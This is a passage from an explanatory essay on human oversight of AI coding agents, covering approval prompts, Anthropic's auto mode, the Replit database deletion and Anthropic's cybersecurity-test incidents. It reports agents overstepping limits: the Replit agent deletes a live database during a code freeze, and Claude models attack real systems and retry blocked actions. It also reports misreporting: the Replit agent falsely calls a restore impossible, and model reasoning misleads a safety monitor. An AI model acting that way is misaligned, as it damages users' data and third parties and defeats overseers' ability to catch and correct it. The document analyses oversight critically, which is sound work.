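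Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 percent). The testers had refused six of the 116 it let through. If a company had used both safeguards and the testers had behaved no differently, they would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. If the two sets of misses had been unrelated, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116, so the commands that the software missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

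The 89 percent applies only to that set of commands. When Anthropic tried auto mode on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what an employee wanted, it missed 17 percent of them. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode where the stakes are high.

### What experienced users do

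Anthropic reports that 62 percent of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission prompts or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts turned off.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with every action approved automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, and typically lasts about 45 seconds.

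Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each step to monitoring the work as a whole. That is plausible, and it would make them backup operators in the strict sense. But people's reasons for interrupting are less reassuring. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 percent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). Stopping a dangerous action was not among the five most common reasons. The people who supervised robots in earlier experiments also tended to step in when progress stalled. A user who interrupts because the agent is slow is at least present, but may not notice a harmful action while the agent is working quickly.

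Nobody can watch several agents closely at once. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who usually runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks in when he needs to. If he divided his time equally among four sessions, each would run unwatched three quarters of the time. He goes back to checking each step when the agent reviews other teams' code, where a mistake would affect someone else.

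This may be automation complacency or a sensible use of time, depending on how much damage the unwatched agent could do. Someone who turns off prompts for an agent that can change only a spare copy of the code loses very little protection.

### Errors that look like good work

A harmful command can be harder to spot than a pedestrian in front of a car, because it may be correctly written and even look like what the user requested. In one case that Anthropic describes, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the running job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to a colleague. In another case, an engineer asked for permission to view billing records, and the agent picked a role that would have given full control of the account.

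A reviewer has to know who owns the job to catch the first mistake, which the command doesn't show, and what the role allows to catch the second. Test drivers nearly always know how to drive, but an agent may use tools that its reviewer has never learned, and companies now sell agents to people who can't program at all. Such a person could read every prompt carefully and still not know which ones to refuse.

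Agents sometimes ask for help. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. But an agent that is confidently wrong will not ask, just as a car that is confidently wrong will not request remote assistance.

Experience with one version of an agent can also mislead people about the next. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic gave several models a simulated hacking exercise that they could not complete within the rules. Claude Opus 4.8 took at least one severely harmful action in 39 percent of runs, Claude Mythos 5 in 82 percent and the newer Claude Opus 5 in 31 percent. Anthropic designed the exercise to provoke bad behaviour, so these are not rates for ordinary use. But a user who had learned how much to trust Opus 4.8 would have had to relearn this for each of the other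 two.

### Time to decide, and what to do with it

Takeover times are irrelevant to someone answering approval prompts, because the agent waits for an answer. But the agent produces nothing while it waits, so its owner may feel pressure to answer quickly if they have deadlines or a manager who counts finished tasks.

Without an approval prompt, a person supervising an agent can have less time to intervene than they would in any car. A command to delete a database may finish before they can read it, so someone who watches commands as they run can prevent only later mistakes.

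People can often undo the damage in software, unlike in driving. A backup copy gives them time to respond after a harmful action, sometimes days, provided that somebody notices the loss and the agent can't delete the backup too. In Anthropic's sample of 998,481 agent actions, about 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That figure is rough because a Claude model classified the actions and some may have been simulated. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions a day would take about eight irreversible ones.

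Acting correctly is also easier at first. Refusing a prompt takes one keystroke and doesn't carry the risk of a collision that comes with taking over a car. But the agent may try again. When Anthropic replayed one of its security incidents with auto mode blocking the harmful steps, Mythos 5 often tried similar actions and was blocked again. A reviewer who refuses one version of a command may therefore face several more, and needs to refuse them all or end the session. Stopping an agent halfway through rearranging a database could also leave the data in a worse state than letting it finish. In such cases the operator has to work out what the agent has already done before deciding whether to stop it.

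### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an AI agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without explicit permission. On the ninth day he discovered that it had deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies (Tom's Hardware, *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*).

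Lemkin expected to catch a bad change by refusing permission for it, but the agent never asked. He had repeated his instruction eleven times in capital letters, according to SaaStr, but it was text in a conversation, and nothing in Replit's software made the agent wait for an answer. The app also used one database for both testing and live data, and the agent could change it directly.

The user seems to have discovered the loss when he returned, not while he was watching the agent. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes a post in which he suspected that the deletion had happened between his last session and the current one. According to a message from the agent, quoted in Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database*, the system was still working when he last logged in. Neither the post nor the message is a log, so it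 is unclear how long the data had been gone.

The agent then told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version was impossible, but he did it anyway and it worked. Like the operators at Three Mile Island, he had depended on the failed system to explain the failure. He later told Fortune (2025) that, knowing what he knew by then, he would have challenged the agent's account instead of relying on it.

Most of the story comes from Lemkin's own posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The company began separating test databases from live ones automatically, made it easier to restore old versions, and started work on a mode in which the agent can discuss plans without changing anything. Separating the databases is probably the most valuable change because it protects the live data even when no one is paying attention. SaaStr doubts that the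 planning mode can enforce a freeze.

### Anthropic's unwatched test runs

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the machines online. The seven test runs involved lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each, with no person involved between actions.

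Nobody was following the logs in real time during the incidents described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), so people could act as a backup only by reading what had happened afterwards. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring would have helped to reveal the problem sooner, and that the company and its testing partner could have reviewed the logs more thoroughly.

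The incidents took months to discover. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July because OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. The next day, Anthropic found three of the incidents, the earliest from April. It found the fourth, from January, only in August because its first search had missed some of the records. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by late July had not noticed anything. The fastest response came from a public software library's automated security system, which removed a malicious upload in less than an hour.

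A person approving every action might not have done much better. In one run, the model first encountered the real company's system at action 1,816. At ten seconds per action, a reviewer would have spent five hours approving steps before reaching that one. Like everyone at Anthropic and its partner, the reviewer would also have believed that the machines were offline, which would have been a good reason to mistake a real company for part of the exercise. The reviewer could have corrected that belief by checking the network connection, but not by paying more attention.

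The models' written reasoning made problems even harder to recognise. In one incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic later gave the record to an AI monitor that looks for reckless behaviour, and the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 percent. Auto mode's checker never receives the agent's explanations because they could mislead it in the same way.

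People can be misled in the same way. In July, Anthropic reported that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims from the models' own statements. Anthropic's reviewers were experts who knew that something had gone wrong, although they were working quickly. An engineer who reads a confident explanation next to an ordinary approval prompt has much less reason to be suspicious. Showing the command and its effects before the agent's explanation would probably help.

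### Do the findings from driving and aviation carry over?

There is a good case that findings about test drivers don't apply to people who approve an AI agent's actions. A test driver watches a continuous scene for a brief hazard, while an approver gets separate questions, each of which stays on the screen until it is answered. Developers can also run the code and compare it with the old version before anyone relies on it, whereas a test driver can't try out a lane change before the car makes it. Anthropic notes that this makes software unusually easy to supervise, and that its findings may not apply where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

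Because of these differences, the takeover times and half-hour limit from the earlier research don't predict how an engineer will answer a prompt.

But much of the earlier evidence concerns people who rarely see failures and face no consequences when they stop checking, and approvers are in the same position. Wolfe's low-prevalence effect appeared in still images, where no hazard was about to disappear. The nurses who double-checked medicines usually heard the expected answer first, much as an approver gets the agent's explanation along with the command. The planted-command experiment supports the comparison, since refusals became rarer as harmless prompts accumulated. It can't show whether the testers were tired, had learned that prompts were safe, or wanted to finish.

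Approving an agent's actions is therefore more like airport screening than driving. Once an engineer turns off the approval prompts and watches the agent work, the research on drivers becomes more relevant. An engineer with four agents has much in common with a remote operator overseeing several cars.

### Asking less often

If people don't read most prompts, an agent that asks less often might be safer. An invented example shows what this depends on. An engineer's agent produces 200 prompts a day, one in 10,000 of the proposed actions is harmful, and the engineer approves 90 percent of prompts unread. The average time between harmful actions that get through is

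**1 / (200 × 0.0001 × 0.9) ≈ 56 days**

A company with 100 such engineers would let through nearly two harmful actions a day.

Now suppose the agent asks only before actions its software classes as irreversible, about two a day. The engineer has more time for each request and might leave only 10 percent unread. But the software may wrongly class some harmful actions as reversible, and the agent takes those without asking.

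| When the agent asks | Approved unread | Harmful actions that skip the prompt | One gets through every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before all 200 actions | 90% | None | 56 days |
| Before irreversible actions | 10% | None | 500 days |
| Before irreversible actions | 10% | 1 in 5 | 179 days |
| Before irreversible actions | 90% | 1 in 5 | 54 days |

The calculation assumes that every harmful action is irreversible, that the engineer recognises each one they read, that harmful prompts are as likely to go unread as harmless ones, and that refusing an action is enough to prevent it. The second assumption is the most doubtful. With fewer prompts, about one in 100 would be harmful instead of one in 10,000, but people in Wolfe's experiment still missed 30 percent of targets when targets appeared at that rate. If the engineer also missed 30 percent of harmful actions, the 500 days would shrink to 135.

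Asking less often helps only if people then read more carefully. In the last row they don't, and the result is slightly worse than asking about everything. Some evidence suggests people would read more carefully. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes before starting a large piece of work, compared with 3 percent of ordinary prompts. But people reject plans for many reasons, such as disliking the design, so the higher rate is better evidence that they read plans than that they would spot a dangerous one.

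Reviewing fewer prompts also takes less effort. Reading 200 prompts at 15 seconds each takes 50 minutes a day, while spending two minutes on each of two prompts would take four. To find out which row of the table applies to it, a company could plant a few harmless test commands.

### Green's argument about oversight rules

Governments often require a person to oversee an algorithm, and Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, thinks that such rules can do harm. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. His argument runs roughly as follows:

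1. The policies allow public bodies to use risky or controversial algorithms as long as a person oversees them.
2. The evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies expect of them.
3. The requirement therefore leaves the algorithm's faults in place while making its use look safe.
4. It also lets the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility, since there is always a person who was supposed to catch the error. That person may become the moral crumple zone.

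Green would put the burden on institutions instead. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could review both before the system went into use.

According to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green pointed out that the people who review banned Gmail accounts have many cases and a tight schedule. This supports his second step. Human review is still popular, however. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes it as the default safeguard in current US proposals for government AI, from the White House's policy framework to state bills.

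Defenders of human oversight can accept much of the evidence without concluding that people can't supervise agents. Anthropic argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. It opposes rules that would require people to approve every action, because they would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. On this view, the fact that people approved 86 percent of the planted commands shows only that one method of supervision is bad. SaaStr still recommended that a person approve critical operations after it lost its database. If a person can reverse a decision, those it affects also have someone to appeal to.

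A company can easily claim that its reviewers are "able to intervene", but the claim is hard to check, which weakens this reply. Anthropic's staff could have stopped any of the seven test runs at any time, if they had known there was a reason to. Green's demand for evidence is compatible with the defenders' position, because a company that believes its reviewers can intervene effectively should be able to show how often they do. His argument is strongest against rules that a company can satisfy just by having a person there.

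### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. Oversight measures must suit the risk, the setting and how independently the system acts. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

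None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those rules would have taken effect. Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and biometrics now have until 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover has until 2 August 2028.

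Article 14 would usually not cover an ordinary programming agent, because writing software is not on the list of high-risk uses, but it would normally cover an agent that ranked job applicants.

Article 14 deals directly with several of the five conditions. It covers recognition through the duty to make a system's limits understandable, and action through the power to reverse the system's output and stop it. It is weaker on watching, because it sensibly aims to make overseers aware that they may trust the system too much, but the Volvo experiment suggests that awareness alone changes little. It also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Whether it avoids Green's objection will depend on whether regulators accept a stop button and a training certificate as effective oversight or ask for results from tests with planted errors.
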